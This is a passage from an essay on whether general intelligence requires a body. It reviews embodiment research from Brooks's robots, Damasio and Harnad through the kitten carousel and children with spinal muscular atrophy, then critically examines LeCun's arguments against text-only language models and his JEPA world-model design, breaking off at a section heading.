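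1. **Standing.** Two programs per leg hold its motors in a set position.
2. **Walking.** For each leg, one program lifts it on receiving a trigger, one swings it forward whenever it is up, and one puts it down again. A single shared program adds up how far forward all six legs are and moves them back slightly if the total is too high. Another sends out the triggers in a fixed rhythm, for example to three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds. When a leg lifts and swings forward, the legs on the ground push back to compensate, and the robot moves ahead.
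3. **Rough ground.** If the load on a leg rises too far as it comes down, the leg backs off, so that stepping on an obstacle tilts the robot less.
4. **Higher steps.** If a leg meets resistance as it swings forward, it lifts higher on the next step.
5. **Whiskers.** Two whiskers detect obstacles ahead, and the front legs lift higher before they hit them.
6. **Balance.** On a steep tilt the lower legs carry too much load, and the third stage would make them give way. This stage switches that response off.
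7. **Prowling.** Infrared sensors detect movement nearby, and the robot walks only for a short while after they do.
8. **Steering.** The legs on the side where the movement is take a shorter backswing, which turns the robot toward it.

The third stage cut the variation in the forward and backward tilt of the robot, Genghis, by about a third on a course with one five-centimeter obstacle. With all eight stages, Genghis could follow a person walking slowly, although it had no representation of a person, a route or its own body's position.

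Another robot from the group, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm began to move when its wheels stopped, without any message from the program that found the can. Its hand closed when anything came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

Brooks supported his hypothesis with the history of life. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reason are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them. This is close to Moravec's argument and has the same weakness, which is that a trait can take a long time to evolve without being necessary for reasoning. Photosynthesis, for example, appeared a billion years after the first single cells by Brooks's own dates, and reasoning is not thought to require it.

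The robots also had limits. Nobody recorded Herbert completing the whole job without a fault, and by the late 1990s no robot built purely this way had surpassed it. Other engineers found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so even a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign the whole controller. Brooks's robot Toto did use a map, but one made up of many small programs rather than a single stored picture. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of this work, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him as rejecting all representation. He had rejected traditional representations and explicit goals but allowed partial models of the world.

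Brooks showed that walking and following need far less internal description than most AI researchers had assumed. He called his hypothesis empirical, and language models are strong evidence against it. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, having learned without a body.

### Enaction and the work that bodies do

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made the more radical claim that a mind's job is not to build an accurate internal copy of a world that is already there. They argued that a creature's perception guides its actions, its actions change what it perceives, and over time this loop determines which features of its surroundings exist for it. They called this enaction.

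Color was one of their main examples. The colors people see do not correspond neatly to wavelengths of light, and animals with different eyes sort the same light into different colors. Bees see ultraviolet, and many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that attract bees, so the eyes and the flowers probably shaped each other's evolution. If cognition consists of this kind of activity, a body is part of intelligence, and a language model has only a written record of worlds that other creatures enacted.

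The color example shows that an animal's categories depend on its body, but not that having categories at all requires a body. People born blind learn a good deal about color from conversation. An AI agent that opens files, runs programs and reacts to the results also acts and perceives in a loop, even though its surroundings are digital. Varela would have answered that such an agent is not alive, but a robot would fail that standard too, just as a chatbot would.

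Rolf Pfeifer's argument, which is closer to engineering, is that the shape and materials of a body do part of the work usually credited to the brain. This idea is known as morphological computation. His favorite illustration was the passive walker, a pair of legs with no motors, sensors or computer that the engineer Tad McGeer developed around 1990. It walks down a gentle slope with a humanlike gait. Gravity supplies the energy, and the design of the legs produces movements that a conventional walking robot has to calculate. Each leg swings like a pendulum, at a speed that depends on its length and how its weight is distributed. In versions with knees, the knee bends by itself as the leg swings through and straightens before the foot lands.

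The principle also works on level ground. In 2005 a group at Cornell University described a walker of this type with small motors. It used about as much energy for its weight and distance as a person does, while Honda's humanoid robot Asimo used more than ten times as much.

The legs may not compute anything, since a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl does not calculate where the bottom is. Even if they do, the walker shows that a good body saves computation, not that computation cannot replace the body. Asimo also walked, but with more computation. Pfeifer's evidence therefore supports the claim that a body makes some abilities easier to achieve, mostly physical ones such as walking rather than abstract ones such as algebra.

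### Feeling and survival

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that good judgment depends on feeling, and that feeling depends on a body that has to keep itself alive. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their memory, language and logic were intact, yet they made disastrous decisions about work, money and other people.

Antonio Damasio's group used a card game to test patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but imposed heavy fines, so ten cards lost a player a net $250. The other two paid only $50 a card but had smaller fines, and ten cards gained $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and they began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks. Damasio concluded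 that past outcomes leave traces in bodily feeling, which he called somatic markers, and that these steer people away from bad options before they have finished reasoning. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials that must keep their internal conditions in balance, so that events could be good or bad for the robots themselves.

Later tests raised doubts about how much of this requires a body. People whose spinal injuries block many signals from the body play the card game about as well as others, and so do people with a rare disease that prevents reactions such as sweating and a racing heart. Damasio had already allowed for such cases by suggesting that the brain can imitate a bodily state without involving the body, in what he called an "as-if" loop. That protects his theory, but it also means brain activity can be enough, at least in adults who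 once learned from their bodies. This conclusion is much closer to Newen and Gallagher's weak thesis than to their strong one.

Damasio's point about survival does not depend on the card game. A system that nothing can harm may have no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another. But developers give language models preferences through training, and the models act on them, so a machine can choose without having a vulnerable body. Whether those preferences are the machine's own is a separate question.

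### Harnad's robotic Turing test

Harnad's argument is about meaning. He calls the ordinary written Turing test T2 and his robotic version T3. To pass T3, a machine would have to both converse and deal with the things it talks about as well as a person does. Harnad's late 2025 commentary on language models, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, states that only a system with T3 abilities has grounded words.

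Harnad thinks a camera is not enough, because a learner has to sort things by trial and error, with feedback on whether it acted correctly towards each kind of thing, such as eating edible mushrooms and leaving the others. A person may need to learn as few as 1,000 words this way before definitions can supply the rest. A language model has learned none this way, so in Harnad's view definitions cannot supply the rest. It passes Turing's written test by "cheating", because it finds patterns in an enormous collection of text by people whose words were grounded. Harnad thinks Turing did not foresee this possibility and would have dismissed it. He accepts that a language model can teach a person a new word without understanding it, just as a dictionary can.

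Harnad's standard appears to rule out simulation as well. A simulated robot handles simulated cups, while the word "cup" refers to real ones.

Harnad's charge of cheating concerns how language models produce their answers, while most definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do. He could be entirely right about meaning, and a language model could still qualify as an AGI under the definitions of Legg, Morris or Hendrycks. This was less obvious when he first proposed the robotic test, because he suspected that no machine could converse convincingly for long without underlying robotic abilities. If modern LLMs pass T2, as he accepts, that suspicion was wrong, and the robotic test no longer predicts which machines can talk.

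He also insists that grounding requires action as well as perception. This claim can be tested, because some animals and people can perceive the world but have had little chance to act on it.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on this question. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around. The other rode in a carrier linked to the first, so that whenever the first kitten walked or turned, the second moved the same way. Both saw much the same changing scene, but only the first kitten caused the changes.

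Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side. Those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart, so Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight only by moving themselves.

A 1970 follow-up showed that the passengers were not merely too timid to react to what they saw. Hein and colleagues covered one eye of each kitten while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. Another experiment showed that the harm was not permanent. Former passengers could still learn to stretch out their legs toward an approaching surface, but they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked.

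Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had been bored. They let some kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars race on a track, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to watch did not. Held also found that people wearing prisms that shift the visual scene sideways adapted only if they moved their own arms, but several later studies found adaptation when someone else moved the arm, or with no movement at all.

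The kitten experiments are therefore good evidence that merely receiving images is a poor way to learn to see depth. They don't show that an animal has to walk, because kittens also learned by paying attention or by controlling a cart. They also don't show that an animal could learn without moving, since even the kittens watching the toy cars could turn their heads and eyes. And a kitten that misjudges a drop has failed at a sensorimotor skill, which is quite different from general intelligence.

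### Children who have never crawled

Human infants also seem to learn from moving around. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies in which eight-and-a-half-month-olds who could crawl, or who had used a baby walker, were better at finding a hidden toy than those who had never moved around by themselves. Children who walked earlier also used more words for place and direction at 32 months.

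These are correlations, and children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a way to check them. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Children with type 2 can usually sit but never crawl or walk. Rivière's laboratory in France tested children of about two to three who had never moved around by themselves, even in a powered wheelchair:

- In one study, 12 children watched an experimenter hide an object under a cup on a tray and then turn the tray halfway around. They found the object as often as healthy children of the same age.
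- In another, 14 children had to track an object that an experimenter had moved out of sight to one of three places. They did better than the healthy children.
- In the third, 12 children understood French words for spatial relations as well as healthy children and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about space. They suggest that children with impaired movement pay closer attention than other children and learn to get things done by talking to the adults around them. They also warn that these children's brains may develop differently, and the samples were small.

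Children with type 1, which is more severe, never sit unaided. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 of them, aged 3 to 11, at a hospital in Milan. Because most intelligence tests require speech or hand movements, the examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signaled yes or no, if necessary by moving only the eyes or eyebrows. On a test of visual patterns their median IQ was 120, and the children who moved least scored as well as the others. The 13 who completed a grammar test were at the 50th percentile. Woll and Sieratzki (2002), in *Toddling into language*, found that toddlers with the disease had normal vocabularies and were ahead of their age in grammar. They suggest that these children work on language while other toddlers are exploring the physical world.

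Newer findings are less encouraging. Shapiro's *Neurodevelopmental issues emerging as patients live longer* reports an international survey of clinicians in which about 43 percent of children with early-onset disease had neurodevelopmental problems, such as intellectual disability or delayed speech. Selection probably explains part of the difference, since the Milan study included only children in stable health who could already signal yes and no. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, notes a similar bias in an earlier study, which found normal intelligence in 96 young patients after 128 of the original sample of 261 had died. Treatment now keeps the most severely affected children alive. Their difficulties might come from lack of movement, but the disease may also affect the brain directly, since cells throughout the body need the protein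 that these children lack.

These averages matter more to doctors than to the argument about embodiment. If walking or handling objects were necessary for intelligence, no child who had never done either could be intelligent, but the Milan study found several with very little movement and IQ scores of 120 or 130. They also pose some difficulty for Harnad's requirement, because they had few opportunities to learn words by physically doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, unless looking, signaling and getting adults to act for them count as doing. If those do count, the requirement is much weaker than requiring a robot with human dexterity.

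None of this shows that a mind can develop without perception. These children could all see, hear, and feel touch and hunger, and they could move at least their eyes. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case, a 60-year-old woman he called Madeleine, who had been born blind with cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She was highly intelligent, and she was well read because other people had read to her all her life. The sociologist Harry Collins used her case against Dreyfus. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins (1996) accepts many of Dreyfus's arguments but asks whether what counts is having a body or belonging to a community that talks. Dreyfus could reply that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, which got hungry and could be hurt. Nobody has studied a person with no perception and no movement from birth, and such a person could not answer a test.

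### From every known intelligence to every possible one

Recent defenders of embodiment often argue from a broader observation, that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make this point in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They add that the complex behavior of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. From this they hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

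The observation is true but proves very little. Evolution works only on organisms that survive and reproduce, and an organism has a body. If intelligence requires a body, every natural intelligence will have one. If it doesn't, every natural intelligence will still have one, because evolution could not have produced any other kind. In terms of probability,

P(all natural intelligences have bodies | a body is necessary) = P(all natural intelligences have bodies | a body is not necessary) = 1

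Evolution produces only organisms, so every intelligence that evolved would have a body whether or not intelligence requires one. These examples therefore give no reason to think a body is necessary. If their having bodies showed that intelligence requires a body, their having cells, water and DNA would show that it requires those too. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated more than 500 million years ago, so complex intelligence probably evolved at least twice. But the second example doesn't help the argument, because it also evolved in an organism.

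In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes 23 requirements for general intelligence, including embodiment, and tries to include only those that any general intelligence would need, not just a human one. One of the arguments for embodiment is that legal ideas such as assault and trespass presuppose someone with a body, but this shows only that people wrote the law for creatures like themselves.

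Bakshi's more interesting argument is about the order of learning. Children handle cups before they learn the word "cup", and their later concepts build on that experience. The latest robot models first acquire their concepts from text and images on the internet, and engineers then train them to move an arm. Bakshi considers this a reversal of human development and doubts that it leads to the same concepts. The difference is real, but it would matter only if the resulting concepts worked less well. Bakshi writes that the strong claim, that a machine without a body must fall short, "goes beyond the available evidence", and argues only that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that language alone cannot.

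Other advocates argue that embodiment is the best route to AGI. *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), by Giuseppe Paolo, Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon and Balázs Kégl, presents the next fundamental step toward AGI as AI that learns by acting, in contrast to language models trained on a fixed dataset. This could be true even if a body is not strictly necessary.

Since every natural intelligence has a body, only artificial systems can show whether one is necessary. Language models are the obvious candidates, but Fellous and colleagues suggest that these models may already have "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the actual kind. They name no task that would distinguish the two. Without one, a defender could dismiss any success by a disembodied machine as simulated, and no result could count against the hypothesis.

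Their hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds, because they define embodiment broadly. They count a system as embodied whether it is "physical, biological, or simulated", as long as it acts autonomously, senses and changes its surroundings, and keeps an identity over time. A simulated animal in a simulated forest would therefore meet their requirement without a physical body. They recommend building embodied agents in realistic artificial worlds.

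## LeCun's argument: contact with the world rather than a body

Yann LeCun also thinks a realistic artificial world would be enough, although many people believe he considers a body necessary. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computer science, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build an alternative to language models. His objections to those models are about what they learn from and how they learn, and have little to do with their lack of a body.

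### What LeCun has said about bodies

LeCun made his clearest statement in 2019, in the first of three interviews with Lex Fridman. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said, "I don't think embodiment is necessary. I think grounding is necessary." When Fridman asked what he meant by grounding, LeCun answered with a puzzle. If someone says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big, "it" is the trophy. If they say "too small" instead, "it" is the suitcase. People can tell because they know what trophies and suitcases are and that big things don't fit into small ones.

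LeCun doubted that a machine could learn everything of this kind by being told. He thought it would need some form of perception, such as sight or touch, that delivers more information per second than language. Watching videos or acting in a virtual environment might be enough. The machine could also be a robot in the real world, but he didn't think that was strictly necessary.

His view was the same in 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that intelligence "cannot appear without some grounding in some reality", and added that this reality "could be simulated". In a 2022 episode of the podcast, also called *Yann LeCun*, Fridman asked whether YouTube has enough raw data for a machine to learn how to be a cat. LeCun thought so, if someone selected the right videos.

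LeCun's idea of grounding is less demanding than Harnad's. Harnad wants words to have meaning for the machine itself, and thinks this requires it to sort things by acting on them. LeCun wants a machine to know how the world works, and thinks much of that knowledge must come from something richer than language. LeCun's version is easier to test, because a machine that lacks the knowledge should make mistakes. Language models now handle puzzles like the one about the trophy, so he needs other evidence that text is not enough.

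### Why people think he demands a body

Some of the confusion comes from LeCun's own writing. In August 2022 the magazine Noema published *AI and the limits of language*, an essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They complain that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of", and contrast the models' shallow understanding with the "full-bodied thinking" of humans. The Hedgehog Review (2023) cited the essay while arguing that language models cannot capture some ways of knowing, including "embodied" ones. But the remark about a stable body concerns sentience, and Browning and LeCun never propose building robots. They recommend that AI systems focus on the world people talk about instead of the words.

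He adds to the impression by constantly talking about the physical world and often comparing AI unfavorably with a teenager learning to drive or a child clearing the table. But a system can know about the physical world without moving around in it, just as astronomers know about stars they will never visit.

In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that a simulated reality would do. Shortly afterward, he mentioned that many of his colleagues in computer vision think AI has to be embodied, while people who work on language often disagree. Since he had spent most of his career on vision, a listener could easily but mistakenly assume that he shared his vision colleagues' view.

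### Knowledge that is not in words

Browning and LeCun start from the idea that every way of recording information suits some kinds of information better than others. Sentences work well for naming separate things and describing how they are related, but poorly for conveying irregular shapes, motion, or the small adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Pictures have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. To show what pictures convey poorly, Browning and LeCun ask what a picture of "Either Picasso or Twombly" would look like. There is also know-how, such as the skill in a musician's trained hands, which the score doesn't record.

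Browning and LeCun infer that text contains only a small part of human knowledge. LeCun has also pointed out that people don't need to communicate what they all know. Browning and LeCun compare a language model to a student who has picked up a professor's jargon. They grant that the model has some genuine understanding but call it shallow. They write that a system that learned from language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe.

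Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2022 that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its memory went back about a paragraph. Current models can do far harder mathematics and process a whole book at once.

People do know a great deal that they never write down. To reach their conclusion, Browning and LeCun also need to show that a model cannot work out this knowledge from what people did write. In the 2024 interview, Fridman pressed LeCun on this point. He said that if he knocked over a mug, people would joke about it, and a trillion such jokes might together reveal that mugs fall and break. LeCun replied that most of what people learn about such things in infancy is not in any text. Neither offered evidence, and only experiments on language models can decide the matter.

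The conclusion also depends on how much of this knowledge general intelligence requires. Legg's and Hendrycks's definitions cover cognitive tasks, so a machine would need only the unwritten knowledge that those tasks use. For example, people who have never surfed lack the unwritten knowledge of how to do it, but they are no less intelligent.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a machine has to learn from images, recordings and other data besides text, but it doesn't show that the machine needs a body. A surfer's know-how comes from having a body, but surfing is a sensorimotor skill, and Browning and LeCun don't think that know-how in general depends on a body. They describe a language model's grasp of words as a kind of know-how.

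### A four-year-old and the internet

LeCun often supports his view of text by comparing a language model with a small child. In 2024 he estimated that all the text publicly available on the internet came to about 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10^13 bytes, where a byte is enough memory to store one letter. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes, or 20 million bytes, per second. The child has therefore received

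16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

which is about 58 times as much as the text. The data scientist Tho Le explains the 20 megabytes in a set of notes on the argument. As Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks it down, a child has two eyes with a million nerve fibers each, and every fiber carries ten bytes per second.

LeCun later changed the numbers. Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news story from November 2026, reports that he used 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each and an optic nerve rate of 2 megabytes per second. The rate is lower because he now assumes one byte per fiber per second instead of ten, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview for a newsletter with links to an investor in AMI Labs.

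| | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes per second from the eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Child's total in bytes | 1.15 × 10^15 | 1.15 × 10^14 |
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text total in bytes | 2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^13 |
| Child's total divided by text total | 58 | 1.9 |

LeCun rounds both of the later totals to 10^14 bytes and calls them about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Even the lower rate for the optic nerves may be too high, since other estimates range from 1 to 10 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, the child would have received about an eighth as much data as the text contains, and at 10 megabits per second, slightly more than the text contains.

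The child's lead has shrunk by a factor of 30, but LeCun still says, as firmly as before, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. If the size of the lead had been his reason, he should have become less confident.

The later figures do support the more modest point that a single child sees about as much data in four years as the whole public internet contains in text. Models already train on most of that text, while cameras can record as much new video as anyone wants. This gives developers a good reason to use video, but it doesn't show that the text lacks anything they need.

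Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more information than a byte of vision. According to Le's notes, LeCun replied that video is indeed more redundant, but that a system that learns by prediction needs that redundancy. No part of a perfectly compressed file helps to predict any other part, so a system trained to predict it would learn nothing. In a video, most of each frame follows from the one before, and a system that predicts frames well has to learn that objects persist and usually move smoothly.

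More bytes don't necessarily teach a system more, though LeCun is right that repetitive data can teach it something. A camera that faced a blank wall for four years would record as many bytes as one that followed a child around, and a system would learn almost nothing from them. Text can also be far more efficient than vision. LeCun says that babies take eight or nine months to learn that unsupported objects fall. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" is 24 bytes, which by his later figures is what a child's eyes deliver in 12 millionths of a second. LeCun could reply that the sentence leaves out the part that matters, such as how fast objects fall and which ones bounce. But that reply depends on what text leaves out rather than on the number of bytes, so the byte comparison adds little to what he and Browning had already argued.

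Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet many grow up with ordinary intelligence. LeCun said in 2024 that touch has a bandwidth similar to vision's and that hearing's is only slightly lower, so a blind child still receives plenty of data. This reply is weaker for Madeleine, the well-read woman who was born blind and had never used her hands.

### Errors that multiply

Another of LeCun's arguments concerns how language models write. A model chooses a token, adds it to the text so far, and then chooses the next one. In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun argued that long answers produced in this way are almost certain to go wrong. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

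*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer:

| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the model's error rate per token tenfold lets it write answers only ten times longer with the same reliability. A page of text is several hundred tokens, so even one error per thousand tokens would spoil many answers that are a few pages long.

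The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not spread evenly over tokens. A model is unlikely to get the next word wrong after "the United States of", while its choice of method in a proof may determine whether the proof works. If a 1,000-token answer involves only ten real decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of error, it will be right about 90 percent of the time. Errors are not independent either. A model that knows how to do long division will tend to get all the steps right, and one that doesn't will fail early. In the extreme case, where one fact about the model decides every step, the length of the answer makes no difference.

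The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to write out their working before they answer, often go back over a step and correct it. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability *c*. If *p* is the probability of being on the right track now, the probability after one more step is

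*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Over a long answer, the chance that the model is on the right track settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*). With a 1 percent chance of going wrong (*e*) and a 10 percent chance of recovering (*c*), that is about 91 percent. LeCun's formula describes the special case in which *c* is zero. The result therefore depends on how often a model notices its mistakes, which varies by task. Mistakes are easiest to catch when something outside the model can check the work, for example by running a program.

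A checker also allows a model to try again. If one attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99 percent of the time, and a reliable checker can pick it out. LeCun discusses such systems with the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He accepts that generating many candidates and selecting the best is a form of search, but says the results are "no longer pure LLMs". He told Gamble that making a model write out its reasoning is a "very, very inefficient" way to approach real reasoning. This is a much weaker objection than the one from 2023, because an inefficient method can still work, and the formula was supposed to show that this one could not.

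The argument has no bearing on grounding, let alone on bodies. A robot that chose its movements one after another, with no way to correct them, would have the same problem. So would a system of the kind LeCun favors, if it predicted the state of the world many steps ahead, basing each prediction on the last. In the 2019 interview, LeCun asked how anyone can plan with an imperfect model.

### Predicting a word and predicting a scene

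LeCun's most technical argument is that the methods behind language models do not carry over to visual data. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word because the possibilities are a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens. In the 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen", where only a few words, such as "mouse", could sensibly fill the blank.

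No such list exists for the next frame of a video. Even a tiny gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. That is too many for a network to assign a probability to each.

A developer could have the network make a single guess instead, but then it learns to predict an average. LeCun gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction. Imagine that it can fall only left or right, with equal probability, and consider one dot in the picture that will be black (1) if the pen falls left and white (0) if it falls right. If training penalizes the squared error, a guess of *g* has an expected penalty of

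½(1 − *g*)² + ½*g*²

which is lowest when *g* is ½. The network therefore predicts a faint gray pen on both sides, which is never what happens. Real scenes contain thousands of such uncertainties, and LeCun says that he spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video in this way and essentially failed.

Other researchers cut video into small squares and treat these somewhat like words. LeCun told Manyika that this "doesn't work that well", because too many details can't be predicted from the earlier frames. His alternative design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable details.

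The size of the number alone does not prove his point. There are about 10^5,000 possible passages of 1,000 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Predicting detailed images is also possible. In a diffusion model, developers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove a little of it. When the network starts from pure noise and repeats this many times, it produces one sharp picture instead of a blurred average, and a different picture on each run. Gamble also mentions Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates worlds in real time for users to move around in.

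LeCun can still argue that predicting every detail is a bad way to learn what matters. A system that has to reproduce a carpet's texture may spend much of its capacity on that, although the carpet has no effect on where a ball will roll. Realistic video doesn't settle this, since a generator may produce a convincing bounce without being able to predict where a particular ball will land.

If LeCun is right about this, a body would not solve the problem. A robot's cameras produce the same continuous, unpredictable data as any other camera, so a method that fails on recorded video would also fail on what the robot sees. LeCun argues that AI needs a better way to learn from sensory data, and he disagrees about this with many roboticists as well as with the companies that build language models.

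LeCun does accept that existing methods work well where the data are discrete and predictable. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports him saying in October 2026 that language models excel at coding and mathematics. He explained to Gamble that in these two fields, manipulating symbols is the basis of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement that intelligence cannot appear without grounding. If proving theorems takes intelligence, which few people would deny, then some intelligence can appear without contact with a rich world. LeCun could make the narrower claim that common sense and planning in everyday situations require such contact, and his recent interviews mostly argue for that.

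### Pictures for a language model

Most of LeCun's conclusions are about systems that learn only from text, but most leading models now also take in images. To apply his arguments to these models, he also has to show that adding vision is not enough. In the 2024 interview, he said that developers usually train a vision system separately and attach it to the language model, and called these additions "hacks". He said that the models did not learn from video, and that they did not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment".

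The first complaint applies to fewer models than it used to, because some developers now train a single model on text, images, sound and video from the start. Such a model has the kind of data LeCun asked for in 2019. If it still fails to understand simple physical events, he can blame the training method, but not a reliance on text alone.

LeCun's position is closer to that of the companies he criticizes than it is usually presented, because both want to use sensory data such as images. They disagree about whether to add this data to a language model or build a different kind of system around it. A company could do either without building a robot.

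### Watching and acting

LeCun's arguments lead to different requirements, and some of them have nothing to do with the senses:

| Argument | What a machine needs if the argument is right |
|---|---|
| Most knowledge is not in words | Data from the senses, or recordings of it |
| A child sees as much data as the internet has text | The same, though the numbers don't prove it |
| Errors multiply in long answers | A way to notice and correct mistakes |
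| Methods for words fail on video | A different way of learning from sensory data |
| Adding vision to a language model is not enough | Training on video, probably by a different method |
| Watching does not reveal causes | The ability to act and see what happens |

Only the last of these is an argument for action. LeCun made it in the 2022 interview, after Fridman suggested that a machine cannot learn just from a giant sea of data. LeCun said that a system needs a causal model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions, and that to learn one it has to take actions and see their effects. An example he gave in 2019 shows why. He imagined asking an early AI system with the mind of a four-year-old what causes wind, and being told that the leaves of the trees move. Someone who only watches trees sees that moving leaves and wind occur together, but can't tell which causes the other.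 They could find out by shaking a branch on a calm day.

LeCun did not think action has to play a large part. He said in the same interview that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, because they can hardly act. Fridman objected that a learner could also watch other people act and draw conclusions from that. LeCun answered that the learner would need some built-in tendency to see others as similar to itself, and that he didn't know how to give a machine one. He also thought curiosity, which leads an animal to explore whatever it is unsure about, makes learning faster but is not necessary for it. The kitten experiments fit his view fairly well, since kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth when they had something interesting to watch.

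He has since put more weight on action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of the AI systems that take actions can predict the results, and warned that acting without this ability might be dangerous. The example he uses most often is a car on a cliff road. A driver who knows the car would fall will never steer over the edge, while a system that learns purely by trial and error would have to go over thousands of times before it learned not to.

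This is a reason for a system to have a model of what its actions do, but the actions need not be physical. A program can learn about cause and effect by repeatedly driving a simulated car off a cliff, and a software agent can learn about it by deleting a file and seeing its program fail. The simulation has to be accurate for the lessons to apply to real cars, and engineers may find it easier to use a real robot than to build a good enough simulation. LeCun himself plans for machines to learn most of what they need from video, with less need for action. He told Gamble that he had been working on this for more than 15 years.

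## LeCun's alternative: how its world models work and what they have achieved

In 2022 LeCun proposed a design for learning from video, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It is meant to produce a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model can test an action in software before taking it, so it doesn't have to drive off a cliff to learn what would happen. Researchers have since tried JEPA on real robot arms, and their results give some idea of how much a machine can learn by watching.

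### Predicting a summary

A JEPA consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that summarizes it. The predictor takes the summary of the present image, together with an action, and guesses the summary of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use one of the simplest versions. If *x* is the present image, *a* the action and *y* the image that actually follows, training minimizes the loss

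*L* = ‖pred(enc(*x*), *a*) − enc(*y*)‖²

The double bars mean the computer subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. If the predictor guesses (4, 7) and the summary of the next image is (5, 9), the loss is 1² + 2² = 5.

This loss doesn't require the system to draw the next image. In LeCun's example of the balanced pen, the encoder can leave out which way the pen falls and record only that it is lying down, which the predictor can get right. Training favors such summaries because any unpredictable detail in them would raise the loss.

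### Collapse

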